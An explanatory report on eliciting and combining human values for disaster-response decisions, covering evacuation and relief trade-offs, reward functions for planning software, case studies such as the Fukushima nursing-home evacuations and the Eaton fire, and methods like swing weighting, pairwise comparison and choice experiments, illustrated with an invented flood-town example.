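# Eliciting and combining human values for disaster-response decisions, and what to do when no reward function is agreed

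## The decisions, the terms and a worked example

Disaster-response planning means deciding how to use scarce vehicles, roads, crews and supplies before, during and shortly after a flood, storm, fire or earthquake. Planners now do part of this with software. An optimisation model searches many possible plans for the one with the best score, while a reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error in a simulator how to get a high score. In both cases somebody has to define the score, and it has to cover several things people want at once, such as a fast evacuation, protection for residents who cannot leave unaided, and a hospital that ambulances can still reach. Decision analysts use *elicitation* to mean getting people to state how much of one such good they would give up for another. *Aggregation* means combining several people's values or rankings into a single set or ranking.

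### Decisions that force a trade-off

*Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work published between 2019 and 2024, distinguishes five kinds of decision: evacuating people, siting shelters and depots, transporting casualties, search and rescue, and distributing relief. All five depend on the same roads and often the same crews, so they can conflict with one another, and there are also conflicts within each.

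Evacuation time can be measured in different ways, and these can favor different plans. *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (2020) defines the minimum clearance time as the shortest time in which everybody in a region can get out, yet three of the four planning methods it compares aim only at the number of people who reach safety. *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays* (2022) compared plans designed for the lowest average evacuation time with plans designed for the earliest completion. The plans designed for the average generally had a lower average but finished later. A planner who chooses to minimize the average is therefore usually accepting a longer wait for the last people out, perhaps without noticing.

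Deciding whom to evacuate first is harder, because a bus sent to a care home is not available to anyone else. Older people, people with disabilities and households without a car need buses, attendants or volunteer drivers. Pu and colleagues describe several models designed around these groups, including one that sets the order in which a hospital moves its patients as a hurricane approaches.

Relief supplies can pull against evacuation time too, because the shelters that are easiest to stock may put all the traffic on a few roads. Kim, Bodur and colleagues (2026), in *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness*, wrote a model that picks shelters, routes and supply depots together. It minimises the number of evacuees left without supplies plus λ times the total evacuation time, in the worst case that the model allows for, and λ is a number the modeller chooses. On a standard test network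 of 24 junctions, with λ at zero, the plan left 7,200 people without supplies and took an enormous time, since nothing in the score discouraged that. Raising λ to 0.01 cut evacuation time by about 95% and left only 34 more people without supplies, which is hardly a trade-off at all. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 was different: time fell by another 17%, and the number without supplies rose from 8,268 to 14,316. (At most of these settings the solver stopped before it had proved its plan the best possible, so the exact figures could shift.)

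After a disaster, responders must decide what to repair first. A crew that clears the hospital road first leaves some other road shut. For electricity, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, describe the usual order: the high-voltage backbone, then the areas where a repair brings back the most load quickly, with priority for lifelines such as hospitals and water treatment. Small or isolated communities can wait much longer under that order. Other authorities go by the number of repair requests. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, examined records from Tallahassee, Florida, after Hurricane Michael in 2018, and found that outages lasted 34% longer in regions with ten requests or fewer than in regions with more. Outages also tended to last longer where incomes were lower.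 In this one storm in one city, serving whoever reported most acted as a value judgment about whom to help first, even if nobody there intended it that way.

The goals do not always conflict. On a 33-node test grid with illustrative vulnerability scores, Mao and colleagues found repair plans that met their benchmarks for both even service across communities and protection of the most vulnerable, at a lower cost than the plan designed for even service alone. So it is worth checking whether an available plan meets all the goals before asking anyone to make a painful choice between them.

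### A flood with four plans

The rest of the vocabulary is easier to learn on an example. This one is invented, numbers included.

A river is rising towards a town. The decision has three *stakeholders*, meaning groups that are affected by it or responsible for it: the emergency managers, the organisations that care for residents who need help, and the hospital together with the utilities. An *objective* is something a plan should achieve, and this example has three: get everybody out quickly, protect the residents who cannot leave unaided, and keep the hospital within reach.

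An *attribute* is a quantity that measures how well a plan meets an objective. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) give the example of an objective to minimise pollution, whose attribute might be the density of fine particles in the air. The town's planners measure evacuation time in hours (14 at worst, 6 at best), the number of residents needing help who are moved in time (200 to 400), and the hours of road access to the hospital (4 to 24).

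Hours and residents do not add up, so the planners need a *value function*, a rule that converts levels of the attributes into a score of how good they are. The town uses the plainest kind, a straight line for each attribute from 0 at the worst level to 100 at the best:

score = 100 × (level − worst level) / (best level − worst level)

A plan that takes 10.4 hours therefore scores 100 × (10.4 − 14) / (6 − 14) = 45 on evacuation time. Four plans are available.

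| Plan | Evacuation time | Residents needing help moved in time | Road access to the hospital | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 h | 200 | 14 h | 100, 0, 50 |
| Assisted-first | 10 h | 400 | 4 h | 50, 100, 0 |
| Corridor | 14 h | 300 | 24 h | 0, 50, 100 |
| Phased | 10.4 h | 290 | 13 h | 45, 45, 45 |

A zero in the last column means that the plan has the worst level on the list, not that it achieves nothing. Fast scores 0 on residents needing help but still moves 200 of them. The straight line also assumes that cutting the time from 14 hours to 13 is worth as much as cutting it from 7 to 6. In practice, people often value equal improvements differently depending on the starting point. In the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a fictional crisis service gains 50 points when its capacity rises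 from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200.

The planners cannot rule out any of the four plans without deciding what matters more, because all four are *Pareto-efficient*. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no other available plan matches it on every objective and beats it on at least one. Fast has the shortest evacuation, Assisted-first moves the most residents and Corridor keeps the hospital road open longest, so no other plan matches any of these three on its best attribute. Phased is not the best on any attribute, but each of the other plans scores 0 on some attribute where Phased scores 45, so none of them matches it on every objective. A fifth plan that took 11 hours, moved 280 residents and kept the road open for 12 hours would not be Pareto-efficient. Phased is better on all three counts, so the planners could drop the fifth plan whatever their values.

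They do this with weights. An attribute's *weight* is the share of the total score given for moving it from its worst to its best listed level. Each group's weights add up to 1.

| Group | Evacuation time | Residents needing help | Hospital access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency managers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Care organisations | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hospital and utilities | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The weights in the table apply to the listed ranges, eight hours of evacuation time and 200 residents, so they don't mean that emergency managers care twice as much about speed as about vulnerable people. A supplement to the UK Treasury's Green Book, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, illustrates this with the purchase of a family car. Safety may matter enormously to the buyer, but it should carry little weight in the choice if every car on the shortlist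 is about equally safe.

Dividing each weight by its range shows how much of one outcome a group would trade for another, which is easier to argue about than a weight. For the emergency managers, eight hours are worth 60 points, or 7.5 points an hour, and 200 residents are worth 30 points, or 0.15 points each. They would therefore accept one more hour of evacuation time if it meant moving at least 50 more residents who need help. The care organisations would accept the extra hour for about four more residents, and the hospital and utilities for 75. This quick check can reveal that someone's weights imply a trade-off they did not intend.

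The simplest overall score multiplies each attribute's score by its weight and adds up the results. For the emergency managers, Fast comes to

(0.6 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × 50) = 65

With the care organisations' weights, the same plan scores 25. Only the weights differ between the two sums; the flood is the same, and neither group is mistaken about the facts. The additive score is a first idea, valid only where the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the level of a third, but it shows how much the result depends on the weights. The weights need not differ much to change the ranking. In the Green Book supplement's made-up example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by five percentage points each swaps the first and second options.

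### From a score to a reward function

Turning scores on several objectives into one number is called *scalarisation*, and the most common method is the weighted sum. Planning and learning software needs this step because its *reward function*, the score it is built to maximise, is usually a single number. A learning system produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Unlike the town's four plans, which are fixed in advance, a policy would also cover the case where the east bridge floods at the third hour with two buses on the wrong side of it. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the general form, in which the system records a separate reward for each objective and a scalarisation function maps the totals to one number used to rank policies. Without such a function, it may be impossible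 to rank two policies, as with the plans Fast and Corridor.

In the power-restoration system of Jiang and colleagues, human values enter through the reward and a fairness limit. The learner is a repair team that chooses which region to repair next, based on its current region, its position and the time. It receives a reward of zero until every region has electricity again, and then a reward equal to minus the average outage duration. The fairness limit is separate from the reward and prevents the pattern of outage lengths in low-, middle- and high-income regions from differing by more than a set amount. On the Tallahassee data, the method shortened average outages by 3.6% and reduced the disparity between regions by 14% against the best alternative tested. But somebody had to decide that the average was the right thing to minimise, that income was the difference to watch, and how large a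 gap to tolerate. A different city might make different choices and get a different repair order from the same algorithm.

Even a reward that looks neutral can involve such a choice. *GREAT-EER* (2026) trains an evacuation system with a reward equal to the number of people evacuated, which amounts to deciding that it makes no difference who they are. *CoRe-MARL* (2026), which redistributes supplies among centres, uses a reward with three separately weighted parts. The first rises with the share of demand met at the worst-served centre, the second penalises gaps between centres, and the third penalises total service that falls below a threshold. *CoRe-MARL* includes the third part because a system rewarded only for equality could achieve it by serving every centre equally badly.

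The effects of weights are also harder to predict in a reward function than in a table of four plans. *GPEvac* (2026) trains a system to route people to exits during a shooting, with a reward for reaching an exit and a penalty for being close to the threat. The experimenters varied the ratio of penalty to reward and measured people's exposure to danger on a common scale. Exposure was 4.4 at a ratio of 0.25. It was 5.8 at 0.1, where policies sent people directly into danger, and 36.8 at 5.0, where the system kept people hidden, which delayed their escape and left them exposed for longer. A designer who raised the ratio twentyfold, from 0.25 to 5.0, to reduce danger would have increased it about eightfold. These figures are medians of five training runs in one simulated setting, and the results between the extremes are uneven, but the increase at 5.0 is too large to be explained by that unevenness.

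Hayes and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which an engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains the system, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. They object that this covers only a few of the possible scalarisations and so may miss a much better policy. A single total is also hard to interpret afterwards. In the flood example, a five-point fall in the emergency managers' score could mean 40 more minutes of evacuation time or 33 fewer residents moved, and the total does not show which. Hayes and colleagues' main objection is that guessing at the preferences of, say, the government that runs a reservoir puts the decision "where it does not belong: with the engineers".

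The engineers often have little else to go on. Kim and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 for their main comparisons because the curve of evacuation time against unmet need bends there. This is a sensible convention for a test, but the position of the bend depends on the roads, shelters and depots in the network. It doesn't show how planners or evacuees would weigh a missing set of supplies against an hour on the road.

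## Deciding whose values to ask for and what to measure

If engineers should not guess the trade-offs, planners have to get them from other people. They first need to choose whom to ask and which attributes those people will weigh. These choices can determine the result before anyone gives a weight, because nobody can weigh an attribute that is missing from the list, and the values of a group that nobody asks may be ignored.

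### Whom to ask

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) counts as a stakeholder anyone a decision may affect who wants their interests considered. For a flood plan, this includes residents, people who need help to leave, responders, the operators of roads, power and water, and elected officials. Residents live with the outcome, and those who need help to leave are most at risk if a bus is late. Responders know what a crew can do in an hour and take some of the risk themselves. Elected officials control the budget and have to defend the decision afterwards.

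Planners can easily forget to consult infrastructure operators. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the reservoir nearest the Palisades fire was empty because the water department had drained it for repairs. The water department had not told the fire department, which in turn had not told the water department that more than 1,200 hydrants across the city needed repair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). A planner who asked only one of the two departments would have missed one of these problems.

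The flood town's list of three groups is narrower. It represents residents who need help only through the care organisations and other residents only through the emergency managers, and it leaves out elected officials. These choices may be defensible, but somebody should make them deliberately. A care organisation may worry about its own liability if a resident dies on the road, and it may know little about disabled people who live at home and don't use its services.

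Relief agencies also rely on proxies, usually their own experts. People who have just lost their homes are hard to reach and have more urgent things to do than compare hypothetical deliveries. Experts have seen many disasters and can foresee effects that a first-time victim may not, such as disease spreading when a crowded camp runs short of clean water. For these reasons, some researchers have asked humanitarian logisticians about trade-offs rather than the people receiving aid.

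Agencies and experts may give answers that don't reflect the values of the people they speak for. Agencies depend on donors, who may care more about a low cost per person than about reaching a few families at the end of a bad road. Experts tend to live far from those people and don't suffer the consequences of misjudging their wishes.

Much of the case for asking experts concerns facts, though. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people will fall ill if clean water arrives two days late, but that expertise doesn't settle how much longer an evacuation should take to prevent those illnesses. Planners can therefore ask experts to predict the effects and ask the people affected to weigh them. They can also ask those people before the disaster, since officials in a river town already know roughly who lives on the flood plain. Proxies are easiest to justify where nobody could have known in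 advance whom the disaster would hit.

Bergup and colleagues criticise decision analyses that rely on assumed preferences or those of a few experts, often academics, because stakeholders' preferences can change the result considerably. In their own study of a German university campus's energy supply, they interviewed eleven stakeholders from different institutional groups. That may be enough to find out which objectives people have, but it is too few to estimate how common each view is in a town.

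Opening the process to everyone doesn't guarantee a representative answer either. After the 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, the consultancy McChrystal Group interviewed 147 people and held six community listening sessions for a review of the alerts (*LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies*). For a later review of the recovery, the county also put a survey online (*Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*). But the first review had found that some older residents weren't monitoring alerts because of a "digital divide", and an online survey would probably miss many of the same people.

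### Ends and means

It is better to ask stakeholders what a good outcome would be before showing them any plans. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney called this value-focused thinking in 1992. In Bergup and colleagues' summary, the analyst starts from what stakeholders fundamentally want instead of a list of options that may be too narrow. The answers go into a hierarchy, with broad objectives at the top and specific ones below, and each objective at the lowest level gets an attribute. In the campus study, software then used these objectives to generate 691 different energy systems.

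The flood town, by contrast, had four plans before anybody asked what they should achieve, and all four involve moving people. If the planners had started from the goal that "residents who need help should come through the flood unharmed", somebody might have suggested sending generators, food and nurses to a care home whose upper floors will stay dry.

A simple way to separate ends from means is to keep asking why something matters. The town wants buses at the care home early so that residents leave before the water comes, and it wants them to leave so that they survive. Nobody needs a further reason to want that, so survival is an end. The early buses are a means, worth having only as far as they help residents survive.

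Evacuation sometimes doesn't help. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma evacuated all their residents, although the homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, studied five of the city's eight homes. They used the homes' records to follow 715 people admitted in the five years before the earthquake, 328 of whom were living there when it struck. The death rate rose from 14.9 per 100 person-years (one person-year is one resident followed for one year) before the earthquake to 39.8 after it, a ratio of 2.68 (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Within a year, 75 of the 328 had died.

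The ratio compares residents before the earthquake with residents after it. All the homes evacuated, so there was no group that stayed to compare with, and the figure also includes the effects of the earthquake's shock and the loss of supplies. The differences between the homes suggest that how they carried out the move mattered a great deal. The death rate did not rise in one home, which had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and government support, and moved its residents once. It nearly quadrupled in another, which had poor vehicles and no government support and moved its residents about three times on average. Three homes left without government help for places that had not prepared for them, where residents slept on mattresses on the floor and medical supplies stopped for three days.

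One home does not fit this pattern. It had suitable vehicles and government support, but its death rate also roughly quadrupled, possibly because its residents were frailer. That figure is an estimate because some of the home's earlier records were missing. Nomura and colleagues also found no meaningful effect of distance.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* measures the harm from moving and from radiation in days of life expectancy lost, for 191 residents and 184 staff at three homes. The residents lost 11,000 days in total to the hurried evacuation, or about 58 days each. If everyone had stayed until 20 June and then left in a prepared move, residents and staff would have lost 27 days in total to radiation. Even at a dose of 100 millisieverts, they would have lost 5,800. The calculation relies partly on survival records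 from Minamisoma, so the same doubt about what caused the extra deaths applies here. But even if the hurried move caused only 1% of the 11,000 lost days, that would still be four times the radiation loss from waiting until June, not counting any harm from the prepared move.

A planner who scored Minamisoma on the number of residents moved within a fortnight would have given it close to full marks. The flood town's attribute, residents moved in time, has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because fast-rising water endangers people who stay more immediately than the radiation did in Minamisoma. The town can reduce the problem by counting a resident as moved in time only if that person reaches a place with staff, beds and medicines before the flood. It could instead try to predict deaths under each plan, which is closer to what people care about but much harder than counting who arrives where.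 A means attribute is often the best one available, but planners need to check that it still leads to the intended end under every plan they compare.

### A structured set of objectives

The harm done by moving people also affects when to order an evacuation. Kailiponi (2010), in *Analyzing evacuation decisions using multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT)*, built a preliminary model of this decision for a storm surge, with forecasts at 12 and 9 hours. Multi-attribute utility theory extends the value function to uncertain outcomes. The analyst scores each possible outcome on all the objectives and weights the scores by the outcome's probability. Kailiponi's model identifies the level of risk at which emergency managers should act, and the best decision depends partly on how precise the forecast is.

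A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the objectives determine that level. Suppose a surge costs 100 points if people stay, and an evacuation prevents the whole loss but costs 10 points whether or not the surge arrives. Evacuating is then better when

probability of a surge × 100 > 10

which means at any risk above 10%. If an unprepared move costs frail residents 40 points, their threshold is 40%. A planner who listed only the losses from the surge would be putting the cost of moving at zero, and the model would then recommend leaving however small the risk. A structured set of objectives has to include the harm on both sides.

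An objective that planners leave off the list can still drive the decision. Before the Palisades fire, the Los Angeles Fire Department did not staff 28 available engines. The Los Angeles Times reported that the State Auditor found the department had based its decision on perceived financial constraints instead of its own staffing criteria. If money will affect a decision, planners should give it an attribute and a weight that other people can dispute.

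The opposite mistake is to put the same thing on the list twice. If a flood-town resident gives the three attributes equal weight, Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor all score 50, and Phased scores 45. Suppose the planners then add a fourth attribute, buses sent to care homes, and each plan's score on it equals its score for residents moved. If the resident weights all four attributes equally, Assisted-first rises to 62.5, Corridor stays at 50, Phased stays at 45 and Fast drops to 37.5. Assisted-first becomes the clear winner, although the plans haven't changed, because residents who need help now carry, in effect, half of the total weight instead of a third.

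Two attributes can rise and fall together without being double counted. Evacuation time and road access to the hospital may depend on the same bridge, but people care about each separately. A good test is to hold one attribute fixed and ask whether anybody would still care about the other. If the number of residents moved safely is fixed, hardly anyone would care how many buses it took, so including the number of buses as well would be double counting.

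### What counts as vulnerable, and what counts as fair

"Vulnerable" needs a definition that lets planners count who qualifies. They might use age, disability, lack of a car, or residence in a care home, and each criterion produces a different number and different people. The definition determines who appears in the data at all, but it can't settle the moral dispute over whether a frail 85-year-old has a stronger claim than a healthy child.

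Records of who asked for help are a poor substitute for a definition. *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that some New York neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others, and that reporting tends to be faster where incomes are higher and more residents are white. Aldridge and colleagues train software to sort building complaints, using a reward function that includes a fairness term. The term compares complaints escalated with complaints filed, so a neighbourhood that files too few can look well served. They acknowledge this and recommend a correction based on duplicate reports. If several people report one broken boiler within hours, the neighbourhood probably reports most of its problems, whereas a single late report suggests that other problems go unreported. The repair requests in Tallahassee could be skewed in the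 same way.

*Models for relief routing* (Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik, 2012) distinguishes efficiency (low cost), efficacy (quick and sufficient deliveries) and equity (comparable service for all recipients). Equity can itself be measured in several ways, which can favour different plans. Suppose the flood town later has three equally large shelters to supply and three delivery plans to choose from. The figures are the percentage of each shelter's need that the plan meets.

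| Delivery plan | Shelter 1 | Shelter 2 | Shelter 3 | Average | Worst-off shelter | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 55 | 85 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 15 |

Plan A has the best average, plan C does the most for the worst-off shelter, and plan B has the smallest gap between shelters. But every shelter gets less under B than under C. *CoRe-MARL* adds a term to its reward to prevent this kind of result.

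Judging plans only by the worst-off shelter ignores losses at the others. A plan that met 56% of the need at every shelter would beat plan A, even though it would take 44 percentage points from each of two shelters to give the third a single point. The average does not depend on which shelters go short.

More elaborate measures can have the same problem. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount towards 1 when one person has everything. Applied to the unmet need in the table, it gives 0.67 for plan A, 0.17 for plan C and 0 for plan B, so it ranks the plans in the same order as the gap does. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) pairs a measure based on the Gini index with an efficiency objective, which helps to rule out plans like B.

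All of these measures count how much people lack, but how long they wait also matters. José Holguín-Veras, who studies humanitarian logistics, proposed counting *deprivation cost*, the suffering caused by going without supplies, which increases faster the longer people wait. Suppose the cost is the square of the number of days without water. Two people who each wait one day have a combined cost of 1 + 1 = 2. If one person gets water at once and the other waits two days, the total wait is the same but the cost is 0 + 4 = 4. Minimising this cost therefore favours whoever has waited longest, even without a separate fairness rule. A planner who adds a penalty for unequal waiting may be counting the same concern twice.

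Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Relief Routing Models for Injured Victims Considering Equity and Priority*, use a relative version of deprivation cost to represent equity. One of their models treats all casualties as equally injured, in which case fairness can mean similar waits. The other allows for different degrees of injury, so fairness may require unequal waits, and someone has to decide how much faster the deprivation cost rises for a worse injury. Medical experts can describe what happens to the body on the second day without water, but weighing that harm against an hour of evacuation time is a value judgment.

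### The Eaton fire

A total can also hide a group left behind in an evacuation. The Eaton fire broke out on the evening of 7 January 2025 above Altadena, a town in Los Angeles County, and killed 19 people. All but one died west of Lake Avenue, in a historically Black neighbourhood, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026). By 10:30 p.m. officials had sent evacuation orders or warnings to 34 zones, according to Los Angeles County's summary of the McChrystal review. That count would have suggested steady progress, even though most of the area west of Lake Avenue did not get an order until 3:25 a.m.

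Whether 3:25 was late depends on when you start counting. The times below come from the same summary and from Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the consultancy Citygate Associates wrote at the county fire department's request.

| Event | Time | The order at 3:25 a.m. came |
|---|---|---|
| First evacuation orders, east of Lake Avenue | 7:26 p.m. | 7 h 59 min later |
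| First reports of fire west of Lake Avenue | 10:50 p.m. | 4 h 35 min later |
| First confirmed burning building there | 12:55 a.m. | 2 h 30 min later |
| Commanders learn that the fire is moving west | 2:18 a.m. | 1 h 7 min later |
| Main fire front crosses Lake Avenue | 5:13 a.m. | 1 h 48 min earlier |

The eight-hour difference between east and west doesn't prove unequal treatment, because the fire threatened the east first. The reports from 10:50 p.m. are uncertain, since none of the addresses in those calls appears in the official damage records.

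Citygate judged the order by what commanders knew and by when the main front arrived, and found no failure. High winds had grounded all aircraft, so commanders could not see the fire's movement from above, and they believed their earlier orders had created a large buffer. The State Auditor looked instead at how close the fire was when people's phones received the order. The Los Angeles Times reported that in nine zones of west Altadena, the fire was already within half a mile or burning inside the zone group. Another zone, in central Altadena, never received an order by phone. The county acknowledged an error there but pointed out that the zone was on a published list of areas under evacuation orders.

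What commanders knew is a reasonable standard for judging their conduct but a poor measure of how well residents were protected. A separate investigation, which the governor commissioned from the Fire Safety Research Institute, found that paramedics west of Lake Avenue had reported embers falling "like snow" and structures on fire. According to the Los Angeles Times, their squad was not assigned to the fire, so the information never reached the people running the response. The arrival of the main front is not a much better measure, because embers can set houses alight well ahead of it. The auditor's measure is the most useful of these for planning because it comes closest to how much time residents had to get out.

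An earlier order might not have saved all 18 people who died in the west. The institute's investigators concluded that, in several cases, the victims may not have known how close the fire was. The reasons for the difference between neighbourhoods are disputed. Citygate found no evidence of bias, but California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation into possible discrimination by race, age or disability, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena* (2026). Separate figures for each neighbourhood would have revealed the difference whatever its cause.

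It also matters whom planners count as vulnerable. Police and fire crews evacuated several care homes, so a count of care-home residents moved would have looked good. But the average age of the dead was 77, according to KFI AM 640's *AG Opens Civil Rights Probe into Eaton Fire Response in West Altadena* (2026), and the McChrystal review identified older people who were not monitoring alerts as a group at particular risk. The flood town's planners could make the same mistake with Assisted-first, which moves 400 residents who need help. If nearly all of them live in care homes, people who need help in their own houses may still be waiting when the water arrives, and the planners will see this only if they count the two groups separately.

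## Asking one person to state trade-offs

Few people could produce weights like the emergency managers' 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if asked outright, so an analyst has to work them out from questions that a person can answer. Depending on the method, the person scores improvements, names the point at which two plans are equally good, states ratios, or chooses between plans. In the flood town, the analyst might begin with the chief emergency manager.

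### Swing weighting

The analyst describes an imaginary plan with the worst listed level on everything. The evacuation takes 14 hours, 200 residents who need help leave in time, and the hospital road stays open for 4 hours. The manager may improve one attribute to its best level, and she picks evacuation time. That improvement, or swing, from 14 hours to 6 gets 100 points. The analyst then asks which attribute she would improve next and how much that would be worth compared with the first. She gives 50 points for moving 400 residents instead of 200, and about 17 for keeping the road open for 24 hours instead of 4. Dividing each score by the total of 167 gives the weights:

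100 / 167 = 0.60, 50 / 167 = 0.30, 17 / 167 = 0.10

Some analysts start with the least important worst-to-best change instead. Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help* describes the SMART technique, in which the person gives that change 10 points and then scores the others. The manager would give 10 to road access, 30 to residents and 60 to time, and the weights would be the same. Web-HIPRE also lets people type in weights or set them with a slider, which is quicker but doesn't make them think about the size of each improvement.

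Weights depend on the size of the swing in each criterion. Suppose planners drop the Corridor plan because engineers find that its road will flood. The slowest remaining plan takes 10.4 hours and the longest road access is 14 hours. The manager still values an hour of evacuation time at 7.5 points, a resident at 0.15 and an hour of road access at 0.5. But the time swing is now only 4.4 hours, worth 33 points, compared with 30 for residents and 5 for road access. Her weights become 0.49 for time, 0.44 for residents and 0.07 for road access, although she hasn't changed her mind. If the analyst had asked how important speed was in general, she would probably have given the same answer before and after, and at least one set of weights would have been wrong. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats swing weighting as the critical element of the analysis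 for this reason.

Before leaving, the analyst should read the manager the exchange rates that the weights imply, such as 50 assisted residents for an hour, and revisit the scores if any of these rates shocks the manager.

With three attributes, the manager only has to rank the swings and score two of them, which fits into a short meeting. Most of the work is setting the ranges beforehand and deciding how to convert levels into scores. The Government Analysis Function recommends building full value functions when a project needs high rigour and rating the options directly when less rigour is enough, then weighting in both cases. Swing weighting assumes that people can judge one improvement to be half as good as another, and that scores on different attributes can be added together.

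### Indifference questions

With indifference questions, the manager compares plans instead of scoring anything. The analyst shows her two plans that differ on only two attributes. One takes 10 hours and moves 250 residents who need help. The other takes 11 hours, and she says how many residents it would have to move for her to consider the plans equally good. Few people can name the figure at once, so the analyst narrows the range with trial figures. The manager says 260 would be too few and 380 more than enough, and after a few more tries she settles on 300.

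One hour is therefore worth 50 residents to her. An hour is an eighth of the range for time, and 50 residents are a quarter of the range for residents, so

time weight × 1/8 = residents weight × 1/4

and time must have twice the weight of residents. In a second question, she wants 15 more hours of road access in return for the extra hour of evacuation. That is three-quarters of the range for access, so time has six times the weight of access. Since the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

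The analyst can also use these questions to test the assumptions behind the score. If an hour is worth 50 residents between 10 and 11 hours but 80 between 13 and 14, a linear score is wrong for evacuation time. If the answer changes when the hospital road is open for 24 hours instead of 4, the analyst cannot simply add the separate scores together.

Three attributes require at least two questions, but each question takes several rounds, and the tests add more. In *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning*, Gralla (2012) decided against this method for a study of busy aid logisticians because it would have required a complex interview with each one.

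### Pairwise ratios

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the person compares two attributes at a time and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose the manager says that evacuation time matters twice as much as assisted residents and six times as much as road access, and that assisted residents matter five times as much as road access. The analyst enters these ratios in one half of a table and their reciprocals in the other.

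| | Time | Residents | Access | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.58 |
| Residents | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| Access | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Business Today's *Converting ratings into importance weights* sets out the arithmetic. The geometric mean of a row of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives the weights. (Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.)

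Two ratios would have been enough to fix three weights, so the third serves as a check. If time matters twice as much as residents and six times as much as access, then residents should matter three times as much as access, and the manager said five. The *consistency ratio* measures how serious such contradictions are. The analyst multiplies the ratios in a row by the three weights, adds up the results and divides by that row's own weight. For the first row, with less rounding, this is

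(1 × 0.577 + 2 × 0.342 + 6 × 0.081) / 0.577 = 3.03

The other rows give the same number here, but with more attributes they can differ, and the analyst averages them. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of attributes. The manager's answers exceed this by 0.029 before rounding. Dividing that excess by 2, one less than the number of attributes, gives a consistency index of 0.0145. Tables of this size filled in with random ratios have an average index of about 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.0145 / 0.58 = 0.025, meaning the manager's answers are about a fortieth as inconsistent as random ones. Analysts conventionally accept ratios below 0.1.

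This convention is lenient. The manager could have said eight instead of five and still passed, with a ratio of about 0.093. Even the small contradiction in the table changes the decision. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Fast scores 65 for her and Assisted-first scores 60. With the weights from the table, Fast scores 62 and Assisted-first 63. So a good consistency ratio doesn't mean the weights are accurate enough to choose between two close plans. It also can't show whether the manager was thinking of importance in general, so the analyst should ask her to compare the swings here too.

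Comparing every pair of n attributes takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, so the number of questions grows quickly. Five attributes take 10 questions and ten take 45, whereas swing weighting of ten attributes takes one ranking and nine scores.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, the analyst describes two or more plans, the person picks one, and they repeat this with different plans. The analyst then infers the values that best explain the choices, so the person never states a number.

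People don't choose the same way every time, so the usual model predicts probabilities. In the *logit* model, the probability of choosing plan A over plan B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

where V is the plan's value and exp(V) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. The value is a sum in which each attribute's level is multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose the manager's coefficients are −0.3 for each hour of evacuation time, 0.006 for each assisted resident and 0.02 for each hour of road access. Compared with Assisted-first, Fast gains 1.2 for being four hours quicker, loses 1.2 for moving 200 fewer residents and gains 0.2 for ten more hours of access. The difference of 0.2 means that she would choose Fast about 55% of the time. Fast beats Corridor by 1.6, and she would choose it over Corridor about 83% of the time.

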